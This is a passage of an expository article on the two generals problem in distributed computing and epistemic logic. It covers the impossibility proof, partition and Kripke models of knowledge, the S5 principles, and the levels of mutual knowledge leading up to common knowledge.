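# The Two Generals Problem: Common Knowledge and Unreliable Communication in Epistemic Logic

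## The scenario, its rules and the argument from the last message

The two generals problem is a thought experiment in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, and in the theory of distributed computing, which studies computers that share a task and communicate only by messages. Two generals on the same side want to attack an enemy together. Either would lose by attacking alone, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. No exchange of messages, however long, lets them attack with a guarantee that neither attacks alone. The problem is also called the coordinated attack problem, the two armies problem and the Chinese generals problem. Courses on networks and databases often teach it because two machines joined by an unreliable line face the same problem when either both or neither must carry out a step. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*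 (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) calls it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

### The story and its rules

Halpern and Moses (1990) describe the scenario in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army camp on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at the same time they will win, but if only one attacks it will lose. They have no plan of attack when the night begins. General A, who commands the first division, wants both to attack at the same time the next day, but neither A nor General B will attack without being sure that the other will too. A messenger normally needs one hour to travel between the camps, but may get lost in the dark or be captured by the enemy. On this night, every messenger gets through. The question is how long the generals will need to arrange the attack.

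They never manage it, even though nothing goes wrong. To see why, it helps to separate the rules from the scenery.

1. Both generals attack at the same time, or neither attacks.
2. If no message arrives, neither general attacks.
3. Any message may fail to arrive, and from any moment on all further messages may fail to arrive.
4. Both generals are honest, and both do what they have undertaken to do.

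A *protocol* is a rule that fixes what each general sends and does, given what that general has seen so far. The generals may agree on a protocol in advance, as detailed as they like, but at nightfall they have not yet decided to attack. An *acknowledgement* is a message reporting that an earlier message arrived. A *run* is one complete way the night could go under a protocol, including which messengers arrive and when. A protocol has many runs because the enemy may catch one messenger, several or none.

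The four rules alone are easy to satisfy, because a protocol under which nobody ever attacks obeys them all. The problem also requires what Dolev and Strong's *Coordination Problems in Distributed Systems* calls "some possibility of attack". A solution is a protocol that obeys the rules in every run and leads to an attack in at least one.

### Where the problem comes from

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem in 1975, in a paper on the design of network communications, and proved that it has no solution. Their version involved two groups of gangsters. Gray (1978) introduced the generals in *Notes on data base operating systems*, which later writers usually cite for both the problem and the proof. The problem mattered to database designers because when a transaction changes records at two sites, both sites must make the change or both must drop it, and they can agree on which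 only by sending messages.

Yemini and Cohen followed in 1979 with a detailed proof that no protocol can work. They called proving protocols correct or impossible "a difficult and cumbersome art" because it lacked formal tools. Halpern and Moses, who quote this complaint, thought that explicit reasoning about knowledge could be such a tool. By the time they wrote, the impossibility result had become what they call a folk theorem of operating systems theory.

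In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) adapted the generals to a separate problem, in which messages do arrive but some generals may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. They proved that the loyal generals can reach agreement by oral messages if and only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. In the two generals problem, both generals are loyal and only the road between them is unreliable.

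### Messages and acknowledgements

Suppose A sends a messenger at ten in the evening to tell B, "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger reaches B at eleven. A doesn't know that the messenger arrived, because A would have seen the same thing if the enemy had caught him. In that case B would not know about the attack and would stay in camp, so A cannot attack merely because A sent the message. B can follow this reasoning, so B cannot attack merely because the message arrived.

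B therefore sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which reaches A at midnight. Both generals now know the proposed hour, and A knows that B knows it. This would be enough if they only needed to settle on a time. But B cannot tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. If it did not, A still does not know whether B received the proposal and will not attack, so B would attack alone. B therefore has to wait for confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived.

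A can work this out too, so A sends the messenger across a third time to acknowledge the acknowledgement. The message reaches B at one in the morning. Now A is in doubt, because A cannot tell whether the third message arrived. If it did not, B is still waiting for it and will not attack. A fourth message would remove A's doubt but leave B unsure whether A knows the fourth arrived. Halpern and Moses observe that each delivery adds at most one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, while a guaranteed joint attack needs every level at once, a condition logicians call common knowledge.

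The discussion so far covers only one kind of protocol, the handshake, in which each message acknowledges the one before. The generals might do better with another scheme, such as sending messengers in batches, giving meaning to the time a messenger arrives, or counting the messengers that fail to arrive. An impossibility proof has to cover every scheme, including those nobody has thought of, so it cannot depend on what the messages contain.

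### Why no number of messages is enough

The proof compares runs that one of the generals cannot tell apart. A small case shows the whole argument. Suppose that, under some protocol that obeys the rules, both generals attack at dawn in a run where exactly three messages arrive: the plan, B's acknowledgement, and A's acknowledgement of that.

A sent the third message. Suppose a second run goes exactly like the first until half past midnight, when the enemy captures the third messenger and then everyone else who enters the valley. A sees the same things in both runs. A sends the plan at ten, receives the acknowledgement at midnight, sends the third message, and hears nothing more before dawn. Under a protocol, what a general does depends only on what that general has seen, so A attacks at dawn in the second run too. Since neither general may attack alone, B must also attack. Only two messages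 arrived in the second run, so if three messages are enough for a joint attack under this protocol, then two are enough.

The argument needs a run in which the enemy captures the third messenger and every later one. If the enemy captured only the third, B might well react, for instance by sending a rider to ask what had happened. If that rider reached A, A would know something was wrong and could stay in camp, so the two runs would no longer look alike to A. The rules allow the enemy to stop every messenger from some moment on, so such a run is possible.

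The same step applies to the second message, B's acknowledgement. In a third run, the plan arrives, but the enemy catches the rider carrying the acknowledgement, and nothing gets through afterwards. B sees the same thing in this run as in the second, so B attacks, and A must attack too. Applying the step once more removes the plan itself.

| Run | Messages that arrive | Who cannot tell it from the run above | What follows |
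|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plan, acknowledgement, acknowledgement of the acknowledgement | | both attack, by assumption |
| 2 | plan, acknowledgement | A | A attacks, so B must |
| 3 | plan | B | B attacks, so A must |
| 4 | none | A | A attacks, so B must |

In the fourth run, B attacks at dawn without having received any message, which breaks the rule against attacking when no message arrives. So no protocol that obeys the rules can have a run like the first.

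For the general case, Halpern and Moses use induction on *d*, the number of messages that have arrived by the time of the attack. They argue that under a protocol that obeys the rules, no attack takes place after exactly *d* deliveries. The case *d* = 0 follows directly from the second rule. Now assume the claim for *d* = *k*, and suppose that in some run the generals attack at time *t* after *k* + 1 deliveries. Call the general who sent the last of these messages the sender. (If two messages arrive last at the same instant, either will do.) There is another run that matches this one until just before that delivery, but in which neither that message nor any later one arrives. The sender has seen the same things by time *t* in both runs, and so attacks at *t* in both. The other general must then attack at *t* as well. But only *k* messages arrived in the second run, so by assumption no attack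 takes place in it. This contradiction proves the claim for *k* + 1. Only finitely many messengers can cross the valley before dawn, so the induction covers every run.

In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) credit Yemini and Cohen with the induction. They also state an assumption that the story omits, which is that the protocol is deterministic. In a deterministic protocol, a general with the same history and the same clock reading always takes the same action. Generals who toss coins can do slightly better, but with a small chance that one of them attacks alone.

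The argument doesn't depend on any message actually being lost. The generals fail even on a night when every messenger arrives, because what a general can safely do depends on the other nights that would have looked the same to that general. Halpern and Moses think this is why knowledge is relevant, since knowing something just means being able to rule out the alternatives in which it is false.

Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, found Gray's proof rather informal and worked it out in full as a chain of runs. The chain begins with a run in which both parties reach a decision. Each later run removes the last message received in the run before it, until no messages are received. Lynch then extends the chain by one stage, changing what the parties initially wanted. This is useful because the second rule can seem to have been added just to make the induction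 work, since it isn't obvious why two generals who both want to attack shouldn't do so without receiving a message.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's statement of the problem avoids that worry. Each party starts with a 0 or a 1, which can be read as being against or in favour of an attack, and after a fixed number of rounds of messages each must decide on 0 or 1. All must make the same decision. If anyone starts with 0, everyone must decide 0. If everyone starts with 1 and every message arrives, everyone must decide 1. These rules allow an attack in silence when both generals favour one. The argument starts with a night on which both are in favour and every message arrives, so both must attack. Removing messages from the end leads, as before, to a night on which nothing arrives and both still attack. If B's starting value is then changed to 0, A still hears nothing, cannot notice the change, and attacks,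 which breaks the rule that everyone must decide 0 if anyone starts with 0. The problem therefore remains unsolvable when the ban on attacking in silence is replaced by the milder rule that one general's objection is enough to stop the attack.

### Dropping the rules one at a time

Each of the first three rules is necessary, in the sense that the generals can succeed if they are free to ignore it.

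The rule against attacking when no message arrives is needed because generals who had met the day before and agreed to attack at dawn, whatever happened, would both do so without needing messengers. The story excludes this by giving the divisions no initial plan, but it still allows some prior arrangements. Dolev and Strong point out that the generals may well have agreed beforehand that both will retreat if no message gets through by a certain time. Such an agreement does not help them, because the induction already assumes it.

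A fixed attack takes no account of news. Suppose that A sees enemy reinforcements arrive at ten in the evening. The generals could have agreed to attack at dawn unless one of them called it off, but the cancellation would still have to cross the valley. If it is lost, B will attack, so A cannot safely stay in camp without knowing that it arrived. B, having received it, has to wonder whether A knows this. This is the original problem with attack and retreat exchanged, and the same induction shows that generals who attack when they hear nothing can never call off an attack with a guarantee that both will stay in camp.

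Next, suppose we drop the rule that the generals attack together or not at all. A announces the attack and then attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks only if the announcement arrives. If the messenger gets through, that one message is enough, and neither general needs an acknowledgement. B runs no risk, because B attacks only after receiving the message and knows that A will be there. A, however, attacks alone whenever the enemy catches the messenger. If A is willing to run that risk, the protocol is a good one, but it gives up the guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone, which the original problem requires.

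The proof relies on the rule that any message may fail, because that rule supplies the runs it compares. If messengers always arrive within an hour, and both generals know it, A can send a message at ten that the attack is at dawn, and the plan is settled by eleven. B has the plan by eleven in every run, so A needs no acknowledgement to be sure of it. Fagin and colleagues require that the two sides use the same clock and that the message state when it was sent. Even a small uncertainty about the delivery time causes difficulties of its own.

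However, good clocks don't make the task possible when messages can disappear. This holds in Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's setting, where everyone sends and receives in step, round by round. Lynch writes that the two generals result was probably the first impossibility result about reaching agreement in a system without common timing, but also attributes the impossibility to uncertain delivery.

The scenario includes the honesty rule to show that the plan fails even when nobody lies or changes sides. Dropping the rule can only make matters worse for the generals.

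### A hundred messengers, and the meaning of silence

A practical response is to send more messengers. Suppose A sends a hundred with the same message and attacks at dawn regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If the enemy catches each messenger independently with probability one half, the chance that all hundred fail is (1/2)^100, which is less than one in 10^30. Even if the enemy catches each with probability nine tenths, the chance that none gets through is about one in 38,000. A can also number the messages "1 of 100", "2 of 100" and so on, so that B can judge from the gaps how dangerous the valley is and how many messengers to send with a reply.

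These odds are excellent, but they depend heavily on the captures being independent. An enemy who closes the only path through the valley would catch all hundred riders. Either way, there is still a possible run in which no rider arrives and A attacks alone.

B could be more cautious and attack only if at least five of the hundred messengers arrive. But suppose exactly five arrive on one night and exactly four on another, and nothing B sends reaches A on either night. B attacks on the first night but not the second. A sees the same thing on both nights, so A acts the same way on both and makes the wrong choice on one of them. Any other threshold fails in the same way when the number of arrivals could be either just enough or one too few. The generals can choose which of them bears the risk and how small to make it, but they cannot eliminate it.

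A cleverer proposal gives silence an agreed meaning, which also reduces the number of messengers needed. Suppose A sends the plan at ten and B acknowledges it at once. If A has the acknowledgement by midnight, A sends nothing more and attacks at dawn. Otherwise, A stays in camp and sends one rider every minute for the next 200 minutes, each with an order to call off the attack. If B has received the plan, B attacks at dawn unless one of these riders arrives.

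If no rider is caught, only two messages cross the valley. The last of the 200 riders would have left at twenty past three and arrived an hour later. If none has arrived by twenty past four, B has excellent grounds for confidence that A received the acknowledgement, because otherwise the enemy must have caught 200 riders in a row. If each rider has an even chance of being caught, the probability that B attacks alone is (1/2)^202, a decimal with sixty zeros after the point.

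The second possibility remains, however. In one run, B's acknowledgement reaches A, and A sends nothing more. In another, the enemy catches the rider carrying the acknowledgement and then all 200 riders A sends to stop the attack. In both runs B receives the plan, replies, hears nothing further and so attacks, but A attacks only in the first. B can learn from silence only because messengers would otherwise have come, so B can rely on it only as far as it can rely on the messengers.

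Database designers face the same choice, and some of them prefer to give up the guarantee of an answer by the deadline instead. Dolev and Strong propose protocols under which the sites never disagree about whether a transaction went through, but a site may occasionally have to wait past its deadline to find out. The designer can make such delays rare. Dolev and Strong conjecture that nobody can reduce the probability of unwanted behaviour to zero while communication is not guaranteed.

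## Events as sets of possible outcomes, and what each general knows

The argument from the last message showed that what a general can safely do depends on other nights that would have looked the same to that general, so a record of what actually happened is not enough. On a night when the plan arrives, the record would include the fact that B has it, but not the reason A cannot rely on this.

To define knowledge, epistemic logicians need only list every way things could have gone and note, for each general, which of these would look the same to that general.

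### Outcomes, events and cells

A *possible outcome* is a run, one complete way the night could go, with the timing left out. Ω is the set of all possible outcomes. An *event* is a set of possible outcomes. For example, the event that the first message arrives is the set of all outcomes in which it arrives. An event holds at an outcome if the outcome belongs to the set. Ways of combining statements become operations on sets. "E and F" is the overlap of the two sets, E ∩ F. "Not E" is everything outside E, written −E. E implies F when every outcome in E is also in F, written E ⊆ F.

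Two possible outcomes are *indistinguishable* to a general who sees exactly the same things in both. Grouping together the outcomes that a general can't distinguish puts each outcome in exactly one group, called a *cell*. The cells together form a *partition* of the outcomes. The general knows which cell contains the actual outcome but can't distinguish between the outcomes in that cell.

A general *knows* an event when it contains every outcome that the general cannot distinguish from the actual one. If P_i(ω) is general i's cell around the outcome ω, then

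K_i(E) = {ω : P_i(ω) ⊆ E}.

K_i(E) is the union of all of i's cells that lie wholly inside E. This union is a set of outcomes, so "i knows E" is itself an event. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this treatment of knowledge to economics in 1976.

### The generals' outcomes

Take the handshake again, but allow for the possibility that A has no plan to send. Once the enemy catches a rider, nobody has anything left to answer and the exchange stops. The possible outcomes are:

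- **N**: A has no plan and sends nothing.
- **0**: A sends the plan, and the enemy catches the rider.
- **1**: The plan arrives, but B's acknowledgement does not.
- **2**: The plan and the acknowledgement arrive, but A's answer to the acknowledgement does not.
- ***n***, for any larger number: A sends the plan, exactly *n* messages arrive, and the next does not.

If each ride takes an hour, only about eight messages could cross between ten in the evening and dawn. The example ignores this limit, so the list of outcomes is infinite, but only finitely many messages arrive in each outcome.

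Now consider what each general has seen by the end. A has sent the plan and received nothing in both 0 and 1. In both 2 and 3, A has received one message and answered it. B has received nothing in either N or 0, one message in 1 and 2, and two messages in 3 and 4. The cells are therefore:

- A: {N}, {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …
- B: {N, 0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, …

Let S = {0, 1, 2, …} be the event that A sent the plan. All of A's cells except {N} lie inside S, so K_A(S) = S, meaning that A always knows when A has sent the plan. B's cell {N, 0} is only partly inside S because it contains N, but B's other cells are wholly inside, so K_B(S) = {1, 2, 3, …}.

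Let F be the event that the first message arrived, which is also {1, 2, 3, …}. The outcomes in which B knows that A sent the plan are therefore exactly those in which the plan arrives. B's cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on together make up F, so K_B(F) = F. A's cell {0, 1} includes 0, which is outside F, so K_A(F) = {2, 3, 4, …}.

| Outcome | A knows that A sent the plan | B knows that A sent the plan | A knows that the first message arrived | B knows that the first message arrived |
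|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Outcomes 2 and 3 differ in a way the table does not show. K_A(F) is itself an event that B may or may not know, and B knows at outcome 3, but not at outcome 2, that A knows of the arrival.

Even on a night when the plan arrives, we need to keep N on the list to describe what A knows about B. At outcome 1 both generals know that N did not happen, since A sent the plan and B has it. But A cannot rule out outcome 0, and at 0 B could not rule out N. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) make the same point in *Reasoning About Knowledge* with a game in which two players each draw one of three cards and the third stays face down. A player who holds the first card knows they don't hold the second. But the opponent may hold the third card, and would then be unable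 to rule out a deal in which the player holds the second.

### The same model with sentences

Philosophers and computer scientists more often work with sentences than with sets. They follow Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) analysed knowledge using possible worlds, and Saul Kripke, who gave his name to the models now in use. A Kripke model consists of a set of worlds, which here are the possible outcomes; a relation for each person that links each world to every world the person considers possible there; and a list of which basic sentences are true at which worlds. The sentence "A knows that *p*", written K_A *p*, is true at a world if *p* is true at every world A considers possible there.

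For the generals, the links form a chain:

N —B— 0 —A— 1 —B— 2 —A— 3 —B— 4 — …

Each world also has a link to itself for both generals. Let *p* be the sentence "the first message arrived", which is true from outcome 1 onwards. At 1, one of A's links leads to 0, where *p* is false, so K_A *p* is false at 1. At 2, A's links lead only to 2 and 3, where *p* is true, so K_A *p* is true at 2. So K_A *p* is true at exactly the outcomes in the event K_A(F).

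The two methods always agree when each person's links form an *equivalence relation*, meaning that every world links to itself, links run both ways, and if *u* links to *v* and *v* links to *w*, then *u* links to *w*. Linking all the outcomes within each cell turns a partition into such a relation, and grouping linked worlds together turns the relation back into a partition. Sentences translate into events piece by piece. A basic sentence becomes the set of worlds where it is true, "and" becomes overlap, "not" becomes the complement, and "i knows" becomes K_i. Working up from short sentences to longer ones, Fagin and colleagues show that a sentence is then true at a world exactly when the world belongs to the matching event. Translating in the other direction also requires naming the events of interest, because Aumann's model contains no sentences.

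Whichever method one uses, a list of basic facts does not fully describe an outcome. In both outcomes 1 and 2, A sent the plan and it arrived, but the two must count as separate outcomes because A knows of the arrival only in 2.

### The principles called S5

Knowledge defined by cells obeys five principles. Together, these principles form a system that logicians call S5, a label that goes back to C. I. Lewis.

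| In words | For events | For sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever a general knows is true. | K_i(E) ⊆ E | K_i *p* → *p* |
| A general knows whatever holds in every outcome. | K_i(Ω) = Ω | If *p* is true at every world, so is K_i *p*. |
| A general knows whatever follows from what that general knows. | K_i(E ∩ F) = K_i(E) ∩ K_i(F) | (K_i *p* ∧ K_i(*p* → *q*)) → K_i *q* |
| A general who knows something knows that they know it. | K_i(E) ⊆ K_i(K_i(E)) | K_i *p* → K_i K_i *p* |
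| A general who does not know something knows that they do not. | −K_i(E) ⊆ K_i(−K_i(E)) | ¬K_i *p* → K_i ¬K_i *p* |

The principle that knowledge is true holds because every outcome lies in its own cell, so if the cell lies inside E, the outcome does too. The principle about what holds in every outcome is true because every cell lies inside Ω. The principle about what follows is true because a cell lies inside E ∩ F exactly when it lies inside both E and F.

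The last two rows are the principles of *positive introspection* and *negative introspection*. They hold because K_i(E) and its complement both consist of whole cells, and applying K_i to such an event leaves it unchanged. For instance, at outcomes N, 0 and 1, A does not know that the first message arrived. These outcomes make up A's cells {N} and {0, 1}, so at each of them A knows that A does not know.

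One can also derive the cells from the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines a person's *possibility set* at an outcome as the overlap of all the events the person knows there. This set is the most specific thing the person knows at that outcome. At outcome 1, A's possibility set is {0, 1}. If K_i obeys all five principles (with the one about overlaps extended to any number of events at once), the possibility sets form a partition.

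According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the truth principle requires every world to link to itself. Positive introspection requires that if one world links to a second, and the second to a third, then the first also links to the third. If links also run both ways, negative introspection follows. But the principle that people know whatever follows from what they know holds however the links are drawn.

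### Knowledge over the course of a night

The cells for N, 0, 1, 2 and so on describe what the generals know once the exchange is over. To describe what they know at each time during the exchange, Halpern and Moses define knowledge at a *point*, which is a run together with a time. A general's *history* at a point contains what the general started with, such as a plan, and the messages the general has sent and received so far, in order. If the general has a clock, the history also includes its readings. Two points are indistinguishable to a general whose history is the same at both. A general knows a fact at a point if the fact holds at every point the general cannot distinguish from that one. This is the earlier definition of K with points in place of outcomes.

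Fagin and colleagues give each general a *local state* at each moment, containing all the information that general has access to. The state of the *environment* contains everything else that matters, such as where the riders are and whether the enemy has caught one. A run specifies all three states at every moment, and a *system* is the set of all runs that could occur.

Suppose a ride takes exactly an hour, both generals have accurate clocks and reply immediately, and any plan A sends leaves at ten. The cells then change as follows.

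| Time | A's cells | B's cells |
|---|---|---|
| 10.30 | {N}, {0, 1, 2, …} | {N, 0, 1, 2, …} |
| 11.30 | {N}, {0, 1, 2, …} | {N, 0}, {1, 2, 3, …} |
| 12.30 | {N}, {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4, …} | {N, 0}, {1, 2, 3, …} |
| 1.30 | {N}, {0, 1}, {2, 3, 4, …} | {N, 0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, …} |

Each hour splits one cell of one general in two. A general can learn from silence as well as from a message. At half past midnight in outcome 0, A has learned that one of the first two riders failed to get through, because otherwise an acknowledgement would have come. Without a clock, A could not tell this point from half past ten in outcome 5, when A has also sent the plan and heard nothing, so A would learn nothing by waiting.

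The complete history is only one possible basis for knowledge. Halpern and Moses also consider definitions based on a processor's current state or the contents of its memory, under which it can forget. Suppose B remembers whether any message came but not how many. B's final cells are then {N, 0} and {1, 2, 3, …}, so B can no longer tell outcome 1 from outcome 3. Larger cells mean less knowledge about messages and attacks, because a larger cell fits inside fewer events. Complete histories give the smallest cells possible given what a general has observed. Halpern and Moses prefer them for impossibility proofs because if the generals cannot do something with this much knowledge, they usually cannot do it at all.

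Under this definition, both generals know any fact that holds in every run of the system, even if they have observed nothing, because such a fact holds throughout every cell. For example, B knows before ten o'clock that A will answer every message that arrives. The analysis therefore assumes that each general knows the protocol and knows that the other will follow it, which is a lot to assume about real people.

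### Knowers without cells

Some philosophers and game theorists doubt that real knowledge obeys all of S5. Timothy Williamson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, objects to positive introspection when knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Suppose B tries to count A's campfires across the valley and can be wrong by up to ten. There are 150 fires, so B can tell only that the number is between 140 and 160, and B knows that there are at least 140. But if there were exactly 140, B would know only that there were at least 130. B cannot rule out that case, so B does not know that B knows there are at least 140.

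No partition can represent which numbers of fires B can tell apart. B cannot tell 150 fires from 140, or 140 from 130, but can tell 150 from 130. In a partition, the first two facts would put all three numbers in the same cell, so B could not tell 150 from 130.

Hintikka accepted positive introspection, arguing that people who claim to know something commit themselves to holding on to it whatever they learn later. But he rejected negative introspection. On his account, the alternatives to a situation are those in which the person knows at least as much, so a situation in which the person has learned more is an alternative to the present one, but not vice versa.

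Something similar happens if B learns from messages that arrive but never from silence. At outcome 0, B considers every outcome possible. At 1 and 2, B considers only the outcomes from 1 on possible, and at 3 and 4, only those from 3 on. At 0, B does not know that the plan arrived, but B cannot rule out outcome 1, where B would know it. So at 0, B does not know that B does not know that the plan arrived. The other four principles still hold.

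Eddie Dekel and colleagues showed in 1998 that standard models without negative introspection are unsuitable for representing people to whom a possibility has never occurred, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some game theorists had conjectured that such models could do this, and later writers have built different models for the purpose.

Partitions suit the two generals unusually well. A messenger either arrives or does not, so two histories are either the same or different, without the borderline cases that arise with campfires. Fagin and colleagues point out that the links form an equivalence relation whenever a person's information determines what that person considers possible. A tired general may still lack perfect access to their own history because of lapses in memory or attention.

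### Generals who draw every conclusion

The other main objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the definition makes people know every consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. Suppose A's message gives the hour of the attack as the last digit of the largest prime factor of a two-hundred-digit number. That digit is the same in every outcome that B cannot rule out, so by the definition B knows the hour as soon as the message arrives. A real general working overnight with a pencil would not know it. Weakening S5 does not solve the problem because, as Fagin and colleagues stress, people in these models have this knowledge no matter how one draws the links. They suggest reading "i knows *p*" as "*p* follows from i's information". On this reading the principle is harmless, but "knows" no longer means quite what it does in ordinary speech.

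Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's responses to the problem of logical omniscience fail. A third response, due to Max Cresswell, can avoid some bad consequences, but Jago argues that it then amounts to modelling knowledge in terms of sentences, an approach that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

The argument about common knowledge has two steps. First, whenever the generals carry out a guaranteed joint attack, they must have common knowledge of it, meaning that each knows of the attack, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Second, messages cannot create this common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed.

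Halpern and Moses prove the step about messages from just two assumptions about knowledge: what a general knows depends only on that general's history, and whatever a general knows is true. The proof doesn't require the generals to have either kind of introspection or to draw any conclusions from what they know, so neither objection affects it.

Halpern and Moses use complete histories to get from a joint attack to common knowledge. If A attacks, A also attacks at every point where A has the same history, and under a guaranteed joint attack B attacks there too. So A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it for the same reason. Repeating the reasoning gives common knowledge. This argument doesn't depend on introspection. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) proves a related result about belief using a much weaker logic called K, which has neither introspection principle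 and allows false beliefs. He assumes that a general attacks only if he believes that the other will, that a general who attacks believes that he is attacking, and that the generals have common belief in both assumptions. But even K requires the generals to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Without this requirement, a general might stop reasoning after three or four levels, and the proof would go no further.

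The usual reply is that the idealisation favours the generals. If generals who automatically draw every inference cannot guarantee a joint attack, slower reasoners with the same messages cannot either. This is a sound defence of the impossibility result, because the induction on the number of messages does not use the concept of knowledge. It assumes only that a general with the same history acts the same way, which holds however well the general reasons.

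The reply is weaker when the question is whether it is reasonable for two people to attack without a guarantee. In that case, additional inferences can count against attacking. A general who stops after two levels may see no reason to stay in camp, while one who continues through every level finds a new doubt at each.

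## Mutual knowledge, its levels and common knowledge

On any given night, one can work out exactly how many levels of each other's knowledge the generals have reached. The calculation starts from what both of them know. Logicians write E for "everyone knows", so from here on *p* stands for an event, and

E(*p*) = K_A(*p*) ∩ K_B(*p*)

is the set of outcomes at which both generals know *p*. At those outcomes *p* is *mutual knowledge*. This alone settles nothing about what either general thinks the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who all come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows.

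### Levels of group knowledge

Applying E twice gives E^2(*p*), the event that everyone knows that everyone knows *p*. Applying it *k* times gives *level-k mutual knowledge*, E^k(*p*). *Common knowledge* of *p* is mutual knowledge at every finite level:

C(*p*) = E(*p*) ∩ E^2(*p*) ∩ E^3(*p*) ∩ …

Whatever people know is true, so each level implies the one below it, and the sets can only shrink or stay the same as *k* grows.

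A group can also have knowledge that none of its members has. If A knows that the attack is on the first clear morning, and B knows that tomorrow will be clear, neither may know that the attack is tomorrow, but they could work it out together. Halpern and Moses say that a group has *distributed knowledge* of *p* if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know *p*. In terms of cells, the generals pool their knowledge by keeping only the outcomes that neither has ruled out:

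D(*p*) = {ω : P_A(ω) ∩ P_B(ω) ⊆ *p*}.

In the handshake, A's cells are {N}, {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on, and B's are {N, 0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. At outcome 2, A's cell is {2, 3} and B's is {1, 2}, so only outcome 2 is in both. At every outcome, the two cells likewise have only the actual outcome in common, so the generals always have distributed knowledge of exactly how many messages arrived. They could work out the number by pooling their information, but they have no reliable way to do so.

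From weakest to strongest, the states of group knowledge are distributed knowledge, knowledge by at least one member, mutual knowledge at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and common knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that these states are all equivalent for computers whose knowledge consists of the contents of one shared memory. They all differ for computers with separate memories that communicate over a network.

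### One level for each message

Let S = {0, 1, 2, …} again be the event that A sent the plan. A knows S at every outcome in S, and B knows it at all of them except 0, so E(S) = {1, 2, 3, …}.

Applying E to this set gives E^2(S). B's cells {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on cover the set exactly, so B knows E(S) wherever it holds. But A's cell {0, 1} is only partly inside, so A does not know E(S) at outcome 1, and E^2(S) = {2, 3, 4, …}. At the next step, A's cells cover E^2(S) exactly, but B's cell {1, 2} is only partly inside, so outcome 2 drops out and E^3(S) = {3, 4, 5, …}.

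The pattern continues for a simple reason. Suppose E^k(S) is the set of outcomes from *k* on. The general who sent message *k* cannot tell whether it arrived, so one of that general's cells is {*k* − 1, *k*}, which is half inside the set. The other general's cells fit. Applying E once more therefore removes outcome *k* and nothing else. So for every *k*,

E^k(S) = {*k*, *k* + 1, *k* + 2, …}.

Each delivered message adds exactly one level of mutual knowledge. If the enemy lets a thousand messages through, the generals have level-1,000 mutual knowledge that A sent the plan, but not level 1,001. Outcome *n* is not in the set for level *n* + 1, so no outcome is in all the sets. C(S) is therefore empty, and it is never common knowledge that A sent the plan.

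Fagin and colleagues conclude that the infinitely many levels in the definition of common knowledge are not what puts it out of reach. If we restore the limit that dawn puts on the exchange, so that at most eight messages can cross, the outcomes are N and 0 to 8, and E^8(S) contains only outcome 8. B sent the eighth message and cannot tell whether it arrived, so B does not know at outcome 8 that E^8(S) holds, and E^9(S) is empty. Common knowledge is then equivalent to level-9 mutual knowledge, and the generals still cannot reach it. Fischer and Immerman proved that some finite level is always equivalent to common knowledge when a system has only finitely many possible states.

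Infinitely many deliveries would help. *Access-based Intuitionistic Knowledge* (2020) mentions an admittedly unrealistic messenger whose first journey takes an hour and who doubles his speed on each later one. If nobody catches him, he visits both camps infinitely often within two hours. A night with infinitely many deliveries is a new outcome that belongs to every set E^k(S), and neither general could mistake it for a night with finitely many. The generals could agree to attack if and only if infinitely many messages arrive. The proof that removes the last message would not apply, because there would be no last message.

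### Four equivalent definitions

Common knowledge has several definitions, which are easier to compare using a case in which the generals do have it. We therefore add an outcome that the story excludes, M, in which the generals meet before dark and A tells B the plan face to face. Neither general could confuse M with an outcome in which they rely on messengers, so {M} is a cell for both. Let T = {M, 0, 1, 2, …} be the event that A tells B the plan or sends it.

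The infinite list of levels gives E^k(T) = {M, *k*, *k* + 1, …}. The only outcome in all of these sets is M, so C(T) = {M}. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer used Hintikka's logic of knowledge to give a definition of this kind in 1972, which requires every chain of the form "A knows that B knows that A knows …" to be true. Schiffer called this "mutual knowledge", so the phrase has a stronger meaning in some older writing than it has now.

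A second definition avoids the list. In van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge's *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (2009), a dialogue between academics, a computer scientist proposes that *p* is common knowledge if everybody knows *p* and everybody knows that *p* is common knowledge. A philosopher objects that this is circular. It stops being a problem if one reads the proposal as an equation,

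X = E(*p* ∩ X),

and looks for the events X that solve it. Such a solution is called a *fixed point*, because putting it into the right-hand side gives it back unchanged.

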